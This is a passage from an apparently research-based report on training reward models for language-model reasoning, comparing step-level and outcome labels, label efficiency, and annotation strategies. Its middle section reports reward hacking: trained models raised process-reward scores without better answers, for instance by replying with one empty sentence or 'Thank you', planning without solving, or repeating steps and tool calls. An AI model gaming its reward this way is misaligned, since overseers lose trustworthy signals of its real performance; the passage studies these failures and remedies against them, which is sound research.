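DeepSeek's published recipe uses no human step labels and chooses the type of reward by how reliably the final output can be checked. Rules score the answers to mathematics, code and logic problems. For short answers that rules can't compare, the company found that a language model given the known answer was also hard to exploit. For open-ended writing, which has no known answer, it used learned reward models and examples that people wrote or filtered.

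One laboratory's account from early 2025 can't establish what other laboratories do. But *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, also describes outcome rewards as widely used, because they are inexpensive and correctness can usually be judged by an objective standard. It says developers often combine them with rules about format or length.

Researchers have meanwhile begun to combine the two kinds of label rather than choose between them. *VeriGate* (2026) assumes that step scores are useful and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of an answer check. Gan and colleagues, in whose model each step can break or repair a chain, use the two kinds of label for different purposes. Step labels on a small number of chains train the reward model to recognise a sound intermediate state. Outcome labels on many more chains then test whether its step judgements combine into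 the right final verdict. Gan and colleagues report better results than with other PRMs, both in choosing solutions and in training. This design lets a developer use free outcome labels for most chains and save human step labels for a few.

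## How does it matter that the model learns from its labels?

Screening items does not change the process that made them, whereas a training label is meant to change the model. Some labels are therefore worth far more than the earlier calculations suggest, but the model can also learn to exploit its checker's mistakes.

### From screening to diagnosis

The closer match in the factory literature is diagnosis, which Mandroli and colleagues survey as a separate field. A planner who screens for defects minimises the total cost of checks and failures, and accepts that the line will keep producing some defects. In diagnosis the goal is almost no defects, so the measurements have to reveal the causes. Engineers usually can't observe a cause directly and have to infer it from sensor readings. The planner therefore looks for the best sensor positions among those that let engineers identify the causes,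 or estimate them to a set accuracy.

Because the model learns from its labels, the most useful place to measure changes. A check on the finished product directly affects what customers receive but often does little to help find the cause of a defect. Measuring unfinished items can cost much more but is often better for diagnosis. Step labels resemble measurements of unfinished items, and outcome labels resemble the final check.

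Final measurements can still help with diagnosis if items take different routes. Suppose each part goes through lathe A or B and then press C or D, and each machine shifts the part slightly. The average total shift is 3 mm for A and C, 1 mm for A and D, 2 mm for B and C, and zero for B and D. Even without measurements between the stages, these totals show that A shifts parts 1 mm more than B, and C shifts them 2 mm more than D. They don't show how much of the total shift comes from the lathe and how much from the press, but engineers can choose B and D without knowing that.

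### One inspection can inform about other items

Deming's all-or-nothing rule works when inspecting one item reveals nothing about the others, but such rules can fail otherwise. *A Discussion of All-or-None Inspection Policies* (Vander Wiel and Vardeman, 1994) examines these rules.

Suppose items arrive in batches of 100. In half of the batches 1% of items are defective, and in the other half 25% are, but nobody knows which are which. Checking an item costs 1 and letting a defective item through costs 10, so the break-even defect rate is 10%. The average rate is 13%, so following Deming's rule means inspecting every item.

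| Plan | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | 130 |
| Check every item | 100 |
| Check 10 items, and the other 90 only if one of the 10 is defective | **67** |

The first ten checks are worth more than the defects they catch, because the manager also uses the results to decide what to do with the other 90 items. A manager who knew each batch's type would pay 55 on average, so ten checks achieve most of the possible saving.

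Chains from one model share causes of error, as items from one batch do. If a model regularly applies a discount before tax when it should come after, a few labels can reveal the error, and training can then reduce it in thousands of chains that nobody has read. Further labels on the same error add less and less. For training, people should therefore usually label only a sample, which is never optimal in the basic screening model. This doesn't settle whether to choose the sample at random or by active learning, which uses the model's own uncertainty to select what to label.

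### How much information does a label carry?

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An outcome label has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A first-error label on a 15-step chain has 16 possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

A label reaches its maximum only if all its values are equally likely. If they have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the label carries on average

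−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) bits.

The table applies this formula to a 15-step chain. Every step has the same chance of introducing the first error, and any error makes the answer wrong.

| Error rate per step | Chains without errors | Outcome label | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 0.11 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 1% | 86% | 0.58 bits | 1.13 bits |
| 5% | 46% | 1.00 bits | 3.07 bits |
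| 10% | 21% | 0.73 bits | 3.72 bits |
| 30% | 0.5% | 0.04 bits | 2.92 bits |

When the model is nearly always right, outcome labels and step-level labels are both predictable, so neither provides much information. On very hard problems, the outcome label is almost always "wrong", but the position of the first error still varies a lot. Step-level labels therefore have the largest advantage on problems where the model usually fails.

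Developers run into this limit when they train on final answers. DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several solutions to the same problem, so it has nothing to compare when all of them get the same outcome label. With G solutions and a success rate of p, that happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time and writes eight solutions, the probability that all eight are wrong is 66%. *VeriGate* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got every sampled solution wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

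The effort a label takes matters as much as the information it carries. At a 5% error rate, one first-error label carries about as much information as three outcome labels. With an answer key, a program can produce the outcome labels with almost no human effort. Without a key, either kind of label takes a person about the same effort, so first-error labels provide about three times as much information for the same work.

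These figures also assume a learner that predicts errors using only the average error rate. A reward model that can already detect a kind of mistake learns little from another label on it. How much the model learns from a label depends on how well it could have predicted that label from the chain.

Outcome labels can also give indirect information about steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that GRPO gives credit to parts of a solution whenever several solutions share an opening. Suppose eight solutions begin the same way and then split into two groups of four. If three solutions in the first group succeed and none in the second does, training favours the first group's continuation, much as it would with Monte Carlo labels on the two steps. The paper finds that shared openings are common in practice.

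*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which a judge trained only on final verdicts must also learn about steps. The outcome must be hard to predict from the solution alone, the judge's verdicts must be mostly right, and the outcome must depend closely on which steps are right. The last condition holds less strongly for agents, which is consistent with their smaller gains in the previous section.

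### What Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case for outcome labels. Its data are a fixed set of n chains, each with H steps, that one model has already written. Each step earns a reward that depends only on the current state and the step taken, and the rewards in a chain add up to a total between 0 and 1. Process supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only the total.

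The learner has a set of candidate reward functions, R, that includes the true one. It picks the function whose step rewards come closest to adding up to the recorded totals. That function can then fill in the missing step rewards, so the developer can use any training method designed for step rewards.

Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this function misjudges the average total reward of any new policy by at most a constant times

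H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

A policy is a way of choosing steps, and |R| is the number of candidate functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given step in a given state to how often the original model did.

Suppose a task has 15 stages with two options at each, and the state records only the current stage. The original model chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. At each stage the new policy is twice as likely as the original model to take that option, so C is 2. But it is 2^15, or 32,768, times as likely to produce the complete chain of first options. A simpler proof would have to use this second ratio, which grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

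The theorem is that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". The horizon is the number of steps, H, and a polynomial factor is a multiplier such as H or H³. To keep the error bound constant, the number of chains has to grow in proportion to H³, so going from 15 to 30 steps requires 8 times as many chains. If the number had to grow in proportion to 2^H, the same change would require 32,768 times as many.

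The main difficulty in the proof is that errors in the learned step rewards might cancel out in the recorded chains but not in those of a new policy. Suppose many recorded chains pass through the same state halfway, and the learned rewards for each half are 0.3 too high in some chains and 0.3 too low in others. The totals would all be right only if every high first half came with a low second half, and every low one with a high one. But what follows the midpoint depends only on the state there, not on how the chain reached it, so the halves combine at random. If high and low are equally common, half of the totals are off by 0.6, and the learned rewards fit the recorded totals badly.

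So for any state that the original model visits often, the errors before and after it must each be nearly constant. A constant error of 0.3 before the state and −0.3 after it can remain, but is harmless because the total is right for every chain through that state. The unknown split between the lathes and the presses was harmless for the same reason. States where the errors vary must be rare in the data, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often. Jia and colleagues apply this argument one stage at a time, so they never need the ratio for complete chains.

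### Why the theorem doesn't settle how to spend a budget

The theorem leaves out multipliers that can determine how a developer should spend a fixed budget. For 15 steps, for example, a factor of H³ is 3,375. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such factors may remain and leave removing them to later work.

The coverage assumption is also doubtful for text. If the state is everything written so far, two chains that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that C then essentially becomes the ratio for complete chains, the quantity they wanted to avoid. The theorem is more useful where different routes lead to the same state, as they can in robotics.

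The guarantee also covers only the value of a policy. As the cancelling errors show, the learned function can rank policies correctly even when it gives individual steps the wrong rewards. A developer who wants to show users where a proof goes wrong therefore can't rely on this guarantee alone.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, quantified one of the missing factors. They prove that learning from outcome labels requires a number of chains that grows as H⁴, and that no method can do better. The known lower bound for step rewards grows as H³. (Ren and Xie let the total reward grow with H, so their powers of H aren't comparable with those of Jia and colleagues.) Their hardest example has predictable transitions and good coverage, so they attribute the extra factor of H entirely to compressing H rewards into one total.

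An extra factor of H means that a developer using outcome labels needs 15 times as many 15-step chains as one using step labels. But each chain has one label instead of 15, so the total number of labels is about the same. Outcome labels are the better choice if a program supplies them and chains cost little to generate, but step labels are better if a person has to read every chain.

*The Deterministic Horizon* finds a smaller gap for learning to verify n-step chains. It predicts that outcome supervision needs n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. The observed ratio was 4.8, at which outcome supervision uses more chains but only about a quarter as many labels.

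All of these results except the last assume that step rewards add up, but a single wrong step invalidates a proof. Similarly, a combination lock with H two-position dials opens only if every dial is right. An outcome label on a random attempt is nearly always "failed", while step labels on a single attempt would show which dials are wrong. For outcomes of this kind, Ren and Xie prove that a learner can need on the order of 2^H chains with outcome labels, even when C is at most 2. Their bound gives at least 8,192 chains for 15 steps and about 268 million for 30.

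This is a worst case. A model that gets 5% of its steps wrong still completes 46% of 15-step chains without an error, so its outcome labels are far more informative than those from guessing a lock's combination. The barrier matters on problems the model almost never solves, where an outcome label carries little information anyway.

Letting the model write new chains during training doesn't remove the barrier in general. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that outcome labels are enough for efficient learning under a related coverage condition. They also show that outcome labels may not be enough even when chains are short. In a two-step task they construct, the number of samples needed with outcome labels grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, it grows only as d².

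Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about long chains by assuming that each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If each step preserves a fraction η of that difference, the final outcome of an H-step chain preserves η^(H − t) of the difference made at step t. In an example with a 50-stage wafer line and 10,000 test wafers, final tests can reveal the quality of stages up to about 47 steps back if η is 0.85, so the line needs at least one intermediate measurement. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 steps, and final tests are enough.

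Extra rollouts help less than independent ones would, because rollouts from the same point tend to succeed or fail together. Emadi shows that if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, any number of rollouts is worth at most five independent ones. Emadi also explains that the theorem of Jia and colleagues doesn't apply in this model because coverage worsens exponentially as the chain gets longer.

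### Which step score is safe to reward?

When developers compute step scores from rollouts, they can reward either the chance of success after a step or the change in that chance. In the pen problem, seven of eight rollouts succeeded after step 1 and one of eight after the wrong subtraction, so the subtraction scores 0.125 by the first method and −0.75 by the second.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step for the change it makes in the chance of success (the advantage) leaves the best policy the same, because the expected changes along a chain add up to the policy's improvement over the model that wrote the rollouts. Rewarding the chance itself can favour a worse policy. For example, five steps that each leave a 60% chance of success earn a total reward of 3.0, while two steps that each leave a 90% chance earn 1.8.

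*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models in training raised their total PRM score by repeating unnecessary steps. Of its two remedies, Clip limits the step rewards, and Delta rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

### Higher scores without better reasoning

A miss in screening lets one bad item through, but a miss in training can make the same mistake more common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains this with a standard training objective, which maximises the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each step by exp(r/β), where r is the step's score, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

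Suppose β is 0.1, a correct step scores 0.6, and a flawed alternative wrongly scores 0.9. The flawed step's odds rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. If the model originally wrote the flawed step 5% of the time and the correct one the other 95%, it would now write the flawed one 51% of the time.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using only PRM scores as the reward. With a PRM from the Skywork family, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for wrong steps would not reject it.

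The experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise almost to the maximum without any improvement in the answers. Even a better reward might not have made the model accurate, because these problems are very hard for such a small model.

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. About 43% of the gain therefore came from style. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing had hardly changed the scores of a larger PRM from the same family. Training a model against a PRM may expose weaknesses that tests on fixed solutions don't reveal.

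Accuracy on fixed solutions is a poor guide to this risk. The Qwen PRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered automatic labels, had done well on *ProcessBench*. It also resisted a direct attack in which Tiwari and colleagues searched for text strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. But ordinary training still produced a model that got a perfect score from it.

Human labels don't prevent gaming either. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward three models. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 training steps. The PRM scored planning higher than solving, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. In other runs, it wrote its whole response as one very long step or replied only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The PRM reads from left to right, so its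 scores couldn't reflect that nothing followed.

An imperfect outcome checker can cause the same problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a flawed verifier raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The starting point was unusually bad, since 56.2% of the accepted answers were already wrong before this training. Still, answer keys have an advantage in mathematics because they are hard to fool, and weaker outcome checks lack that advantage.

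### Which remedies have worked?

Cheng and colleagues judged each chain by its lowest step score instead of the sum, so an extra planning step can't raise the chain's score and a single bad step can lower it. This delayed gaming from training step 25 to about step 270 but didn't prevent it. They then added the answer key for a tenth of the problems, which kept training stable. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, using the best saved version of each model.

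| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, lowest step score | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| The same PRM, with the key for 10% of problems | **47.6%** | **53.3%** | **43.3%** |

The runs that used the PRM also needed about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of the runs that used the answer key. The five-point gain in the middle column is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 points of it come from a single set of 40 problems. The gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other models are more evenly spread. The remedy isn't fully reliable, since training collapsed when Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a similar mix of rewards.

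*VeriGate* uses step scores only when every sampled solution has a wrong answer. Otherwise, it uses only the answer key. The averages cover six problem sets for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer key only | 24.8% |
| PRM score for the whole chain | 10.0% |
| The same score, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| *VeriGate*'s step-by-step scores, always | 21.7% |
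| *VeriGate*'s step-by-step scores, only when every answer is wrong | **27.8%** |

Restricting when the PRM applies mattered more than changing how training used its scores. The full method beat training on the answer key by 3.0 points on this model and 1.6 on a larger one, though most of the 3.0-point gain came from one set of problems. Because the PRM applies only where outcome labels carry no information, its mistakes can never override a correct answer.

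In long agent tasks, step scores may be most useful early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a model to edit film trailers. One language model judged each action, and another helped judge the results. At first the step rewards improved the model's tool use. But when the weight on these rewards stayed constant, the model began to reason at excessive length and repeat tool calls, and its step rewards kept rising while its results got worse.

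Zhao and colleagues then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The final score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on outcomes alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the gain came from the longest task, which took more than 60 turns on average and where the score rose from 0.201 with outcomes alone to 0.293. On the three shorter tasks, the step rewards added at most 10.4% to the score. This agrees with the theory that outcome labels give less information about single steps as chains get longer.

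Penalties can be safer than rewards, because a model can't raise its score by collecting them. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a judge that looked for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and notes that an agent could satisfy it by running the same test several times. The remedy was a set of rules against such behaviour, checked by code. An agent loses a point for breaking a rule but gains nothing for obeying it. These rules cover only the tricks the developers have already thought of.

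Detecting a new trick requires a measure that the training didn't use, so *VeriGate* also scored its chains with a second PRM. The model trained directly on the first PRM's scores scored 0.51 on that PRM and 0.03 on the second, while the model trained with the restriction scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both got under 2% of these very hard problems right, so their answers would not have shown the difference. A second PRM may miss some of the same errors as the first, so on problems without an answer key, human labels on newly written chains are a more reliable test. They are useful for this even if the developer never trains on them.

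## Which chains and steps should people label?

A developer with a fixed number of annotator hours has to choose which chains people read and how far into each one they go. Both choices matter because a reward model learns little from a label it could have predicted.

### Wrong answers that look right

Labelling a chain with an obvious mistake is a poor use of an annotator's time, because the current PRM already gives it a low score. Lightman and colleagues instead looked for "convincing" wrong answers, which are solutions that their best PRM so far scored highly but whose final answers were wrong according to the answer key. Unless the final answer was misgraded, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in such a solution, so labelling the steps will correct at least one error.

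They collected most of their labels this way, in ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, the PRM ranked them, and people labelled the highest-ranked wrong ones. The team then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. Although most of these solutions were wrong, 74% of the step labels marked correct steps, because annotators also labelled the correct steps before the first wrong one.

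Testing this selection method with human labels would have cost too much, so the team used the large PRM as the labeler, as in its other small experiment. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Four fifths of the solutions chosen for labelling were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained. Choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

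That figure may not hold for human labels. It comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest selected set, 200 of the 1,000 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its line. Lightman and colleagues suspect its solutions were too alike. When they retrained the selecting PRM during the simulation, as they had in the real project, training became unstable and the results were no better.

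The 2.6 figure is also based on the number of solutions labeled, not the time spent labeling them. The mistake in a convincing solution is probably hard to find, and if such a solution takes twice as long to label, the gain in human time falls from 2.6 to 1.3. The method also needs an answer key to identify the wrong answers.

### Chains that the reward model is unsure about

Without an answer key, a developer can select chains by the PRM's own uncertainty. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, call their version of this ActPRM. Their PRM has many output heads, which are small classifiers that share one language model but start from different random values. Each head scores every step. A chain goes to the annotator if, at any step up to and including the first predicted error,

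- the average score is between 0.05 and 0.95, or
- the standard deviation of the heads' scores is above 0.005.

The first predicted error is the first step with an average score below 0.5. If three heads score a step at 0.90, 0.55 and 0.35, the average is 0.60 and the chain needs a label. Uncertainty about later steps doesn't count, since labeling stops at the first error.

The annotator was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In a test on 100,000 chains, the PRM trained on half of the labels reached an F1 score of 67.3 on *ProcessBench*, the human-labelled test set by Zheng and colleagues. Labelling every chain gave about the same score. Choosing half of the labels at random gave a score 3.3 points lower.

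Duan and colleagues then applied the filter to 1,061,763 new chains and labelled the 563,030 that it kept. Their PRM scored 75.0, compared with 73.5 for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered automatic labels. Duan and colleagues estimate that their labelling used 6% as much generated text. To check that selection was responsible, they also trained on 256,000 of the selected chains and, separately, on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The selected chains gave clearly better results.

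No people labelled chains in these experiments, so the savings are in computing. They might be smaller with human annotators, since the chains on which an ensemble's models disagree may also make people hesitate and disagree.

Selecting by uncertainty also misses wrong steps that every head confidently accepts. A chain with such a step reaches the annotator only if the heads are uncertain about another step. Because the heads share a language model, they are more likely to accept the same wrong steps. Searching for convincing wrong answers finds these mistakes, but only where there is an answer key. A developer without a key therefore also needs people to label some randomly chosen chains.

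### Should an annotator start in the middle?

The obvious way to label a chain is to read from the top and stop at the first wrong step. Binary search looks faster. Suppose a 30-step chain has its first error at step 11. The labeler checks the first 15 steps and finds an error, then checks the first 8 and finds none. Checking the first 12, 10 and 11 steps then identifies step 11. Five checks are enough wherever the first error is, because each one roughly halves the number of possible positions.

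*Optimal parallel inspection for finding the first nonconforming unit in a batch* considers a process that may fail partway through a batch, much as a model may go wrong partway through a chain. It recommends inspecting the units that most reduce uncertainty about where the first bad one is, which aren't always in the middle. If a model gets 5% of its steps wrong and its 30-step chain contains an error, the first error is about equally likely to fall in the first 10 steps or the last 20, so the search should start at step 10.

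Binary search works only if each check reliably reveals any earlier error, which requires both defect persistence and signal persistence. Even when both hold, it rarely helps a human annotator. To say that the first 15 steps contain an error, an annotator normally has to find one. If they read in order, they would find it at step 11, and the remaining four checks would be unnecessary. An annotator who reread each stretch from the start would read 56 steps instead of 11.

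Annotators can save time by using binary search to find the first error if they can test the state of the work without reading the steps that led to it. For example, they might run a half-finished program or recompute an intermediate result by another method. If the first error is equally likely at any of 30 steps, reading in order takes 15.5 steps on average. Binary search needs up to five tests, so it is faster only if each test takes less time than reading about three steps. A 200-step chain needs up to eight tests, and each can take as long as reading about 12 steps. Long agent runs are therefore the best candidates for this method.

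### Binary search with rollouts

Binary search suits Monte Carlo labels much better than human labels, because a rollout tests a partial chain without anyone reading it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this use in a method called OmegaPRM. OmegaPRM takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and samples eight rollouts from the first half. If any rollout reaches the right answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half.

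Luo and colleagues divide each solution into about 16 pieces of equal length, regardless of where its steps end. They find the first bad piece in four checks, using 32 rollouts instead of the 128 needed to test every piece.

OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts, many of which are new wrong solutions that it can search in turn. It prefers wrong rollouts from points where the model usually succeeds, an idea that Luo and colleagues took from the convincing wrong answers of Lightman and colleagues. With c as the share of successful rollouts from a point, a wrong rollout gets the score

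0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length in tokens / 500),

plus a bonus if the method has rarely visited that point. A 500-token rollout scores 0.83 if seven of eight rollouts from the same point succeed, and 0.49 if only one does.

With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from testing every step. Binary search over 16 pieces can account for only about a fourfold gain, so most of the 75-fold difference must come from reusing rollouts. Many of the examples therefore share the same openings, which makes them less useful than the same number of separate examples. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of them.

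They then compared PRMs by using them to weight the votes among 64 solutions.

| Labels behind the PRM | Gemini Pro, MATH-500 | Gemma 2 27B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OmegaPRM | **69.4%** | **58.2%** |

With OmegaPRM's labels, Gemini Pro solves nine more of the 500 problems than with human labels, and Gemma solves five more. Part of Gemini Pro's gain may come from a better match between the training data and the test, because OmegaPRM's labels cover Gemini Pro's own solutions, while the human labels in PRM800K cover solutions by an OpenAI model.

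### When binary search goes wrong

Luo and colleagues derive the search by assuming that rollouts give no false verdicts, although they acknowledge that real rollouts do. One false verdict can send the search permanently into the wrong half. The search finds the error at step 11 only if all eight rollouts fail at each of the three checks that include that step. If each rollout has a one-in-eight chance of recovering from the error, all eight fail 34% of the time at a single check and 4% of the time at all three. Testing every step in order would correctly reject that step 34% of the time.

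With a recovery rate of 1%, the figures are 79% for binary search and 92% for testing in order. Binary search therefore works best with models that rarely correct themselves.

Repairs within the original chain cause another problem. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* shows that if each step only adds to the argument, a partial chain stays wrong once it goes wrong. If steps can withdraw earlier claims, the work may be wrong after step 5, right again after step 9 and wrong again after step 22. A search that checked the work up to step 15 would find nothing wrong and would end at step 22. Step 22 isn't the first error, but it is the step that spoiled the answer. The paper's remedy is to remove withdrawn claims from each partial chain before a PRM evaluates it.

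### What followed OmegaPRM?

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search for the first error to the difficulty of the problem. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come earlier on harder problems. The search therefore starts about a quarter of the way through the chain on hard problems, halfway through on medium ones and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. It also samples more rollouts for hard problems. Together, these changes cut labelling costs by 64% compared with testing the steps in order.

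They also count a step as wrong if the model's chance of success after it is at most half its chance from the question alone. This replaces the rule that a step is right if one rollout from it succeeds. If the model solves the pen problem seven times in eight from the start but only once in eight after the wrong subtraction, the ratio is one seventh, so the subtraction counts as wrong.

A PRM trained on 50,000 of these labels beat one trained on PRM800K's 800,000 human labels on two of the three models tested. The margins on MATH-500 were 2.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

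Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, vary the number of rollouts per step. They start with six and add more, up to 32, only while the estimated chance of success remains uncertain. They report 76.2% on MATH-500 when their PRM guides another model, but they also say they built its training data partly from MATH-500 problems, so that score is weak evidence. *MM-PRM* (2025) applies OmegaPRM's approach to mathematics problems with images.

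Rollouts can still be expensive. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that generating one training example through tree search with rollouts can take up to 20 million tokens and cost as much as hundreds of dollars. At that price, an expert labeler might be cheaper.

Some newer methods avoid rollouts. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how much each step raises the model's probability for the right answer relative to a wrong one. This takes over 80% less computation than Monte Carlo labeling. Rizvi and colleagues' method compares each step with a reference solution and uses less than half as many tokens as tree search. The two kinds of label had complementary strengths in catching errors and avoiding false alarms, so Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining them.

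### Mixing human and automatic labels

Automatic labels cost less than human labels but are flawed, so a developer can use them for most steps and have people label the steps where human judgment matters most. Luo and colleagues suggest combining the two in future work. Researchers have tried several versions of this, though often on other kinds of data.

Human labels can help calibrate automatic ones. Sun and colleagues chose their cutoff of one half by comparing rollout results with 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), which classifies harmful behaviour in reasoning chains, eight people labelled a subset of sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences, using some of the human labels as examples. The paper checks the automatic labels by showing that each category is about as common in them as in the human labels. This check is weak because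 a model can get the proportions right while mislabelling many individual sentences.

A better check is to have people relabel a random sample of the steps that the model labelled. If they relabel 400 steps and find that 10% of the model's labels are wrong, its true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. They need the same sample size whether the model has labelled ten thousand steps or ten million.

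People can also label the steps on which models disagree. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for transcribing historical documents, two models label each item independently. The system accepts the labels they agree on and sends the other items to a person. For step labels, the method's value would depend on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model mislabels 10% of steps.

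| How often both models are wrong | Steps sent to a person | Errors among the accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 18% | 1.2% |
| 5% (shared mistakes) | 10% | 5.6% |

When the models share mistakes, they disagree less often, so people have fewer steps to check and the scheme looks more efficient, but more of the accepted labels are wrong. The developer can't detect this from the disagreements alone, so people also have to check a sample of the steps on which the models agree. In 200 such steps, they would find about 2 errors if the models' mistakes were independent and about 11 if the models shared half of them.

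Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between expensive true labels and cheap human comparisons of two automatic labels in *Labels or Preferences?*. They prove that without some true labels, an estimate can stay wrong however much other data the developer collects. The comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Their theory covers estimating a statistic, such as the link between cautious wording and politeness, so it supports the general principle but gives no ratio of true labels to comparisons for training a PRM.

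In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme that mixes a model's own majority answers with true answers as outcome labels. When a model trained only on its majority answers, its accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as those answers got worse. Their method keeps the majority answers that look reliable, obtains true answers for the 20% of problems where it expects a label to change training most, and discards the rest.

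Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, and training rewards them for it. If the other three are right, supplying the true answer moves the reward to them. If the other three are also wrong, it only removes the reward from the five. By the measure Wang and colleagues use, the true answer changes the training signal twice as much in the first case.

Annotators can also correct steps instead of only judging them. In *ToolComp* (2025), a test of agents that use tools, annotators corrected each wrong action before the model continued, which produced a label, a better action and eventually a complete valid run. In the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' work, annotators could write their own step if every suggested one was wrong. The solutions often got stuck in reasonable steps that made little progress, or in wrong steps that needed constant correction. Correcting a model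 as it works is more attractive when a wrong action would waste an expensive tool call.

### What do human labels add if a PRM can learn without any?

The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without labels, which did well as a reward in training, relies on a language model's existing ability to judge whether a step is correct. For each possible position of the first error, the method inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the supposed error, then adds up the log probabilities that the language model assigns to these signs. The PRM learns to pick the positions with the highest totals.

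The method scores several chains together, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. This raised the F1 score on *ProcessBench* from about 37 to 48. Training took 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the same PRM with human labels.

| Source of the step labels | Average F1 on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels | 28.9 |
| No labels | 48.4 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
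| QwQ-32B, on chains selected by ActPRM | **75.0** |

The comparison is rough because the PRM without labels started from a general model with 14 billion parameters, while the others started from a mathematics model half that size. Human labels seem to help a PRM locate errors, but labels from a strong reasoning model seem to help more, at least on this kind of mathematics. QwQ-32B itself scored 81.6. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may locate errors less well than the best supervised ones, but argue that it doesn't need to do this perfectly to be useful for choosing solutions or rewarding a model.

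Every score in the table depends on the human labels in *ProcessBench*. Without them, a developer would have no independent way to tell that Monte Carlo labels are much worse than QwQ-32B's at locating errors. Researchers have used these 3,400 labelled solutions to evaluate methods that label hundreds of thousands of chains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels similarly for preferences between responses. Verified human judgements guide the models that label the rest, and a separate human-labelled set serves as a check after each round.

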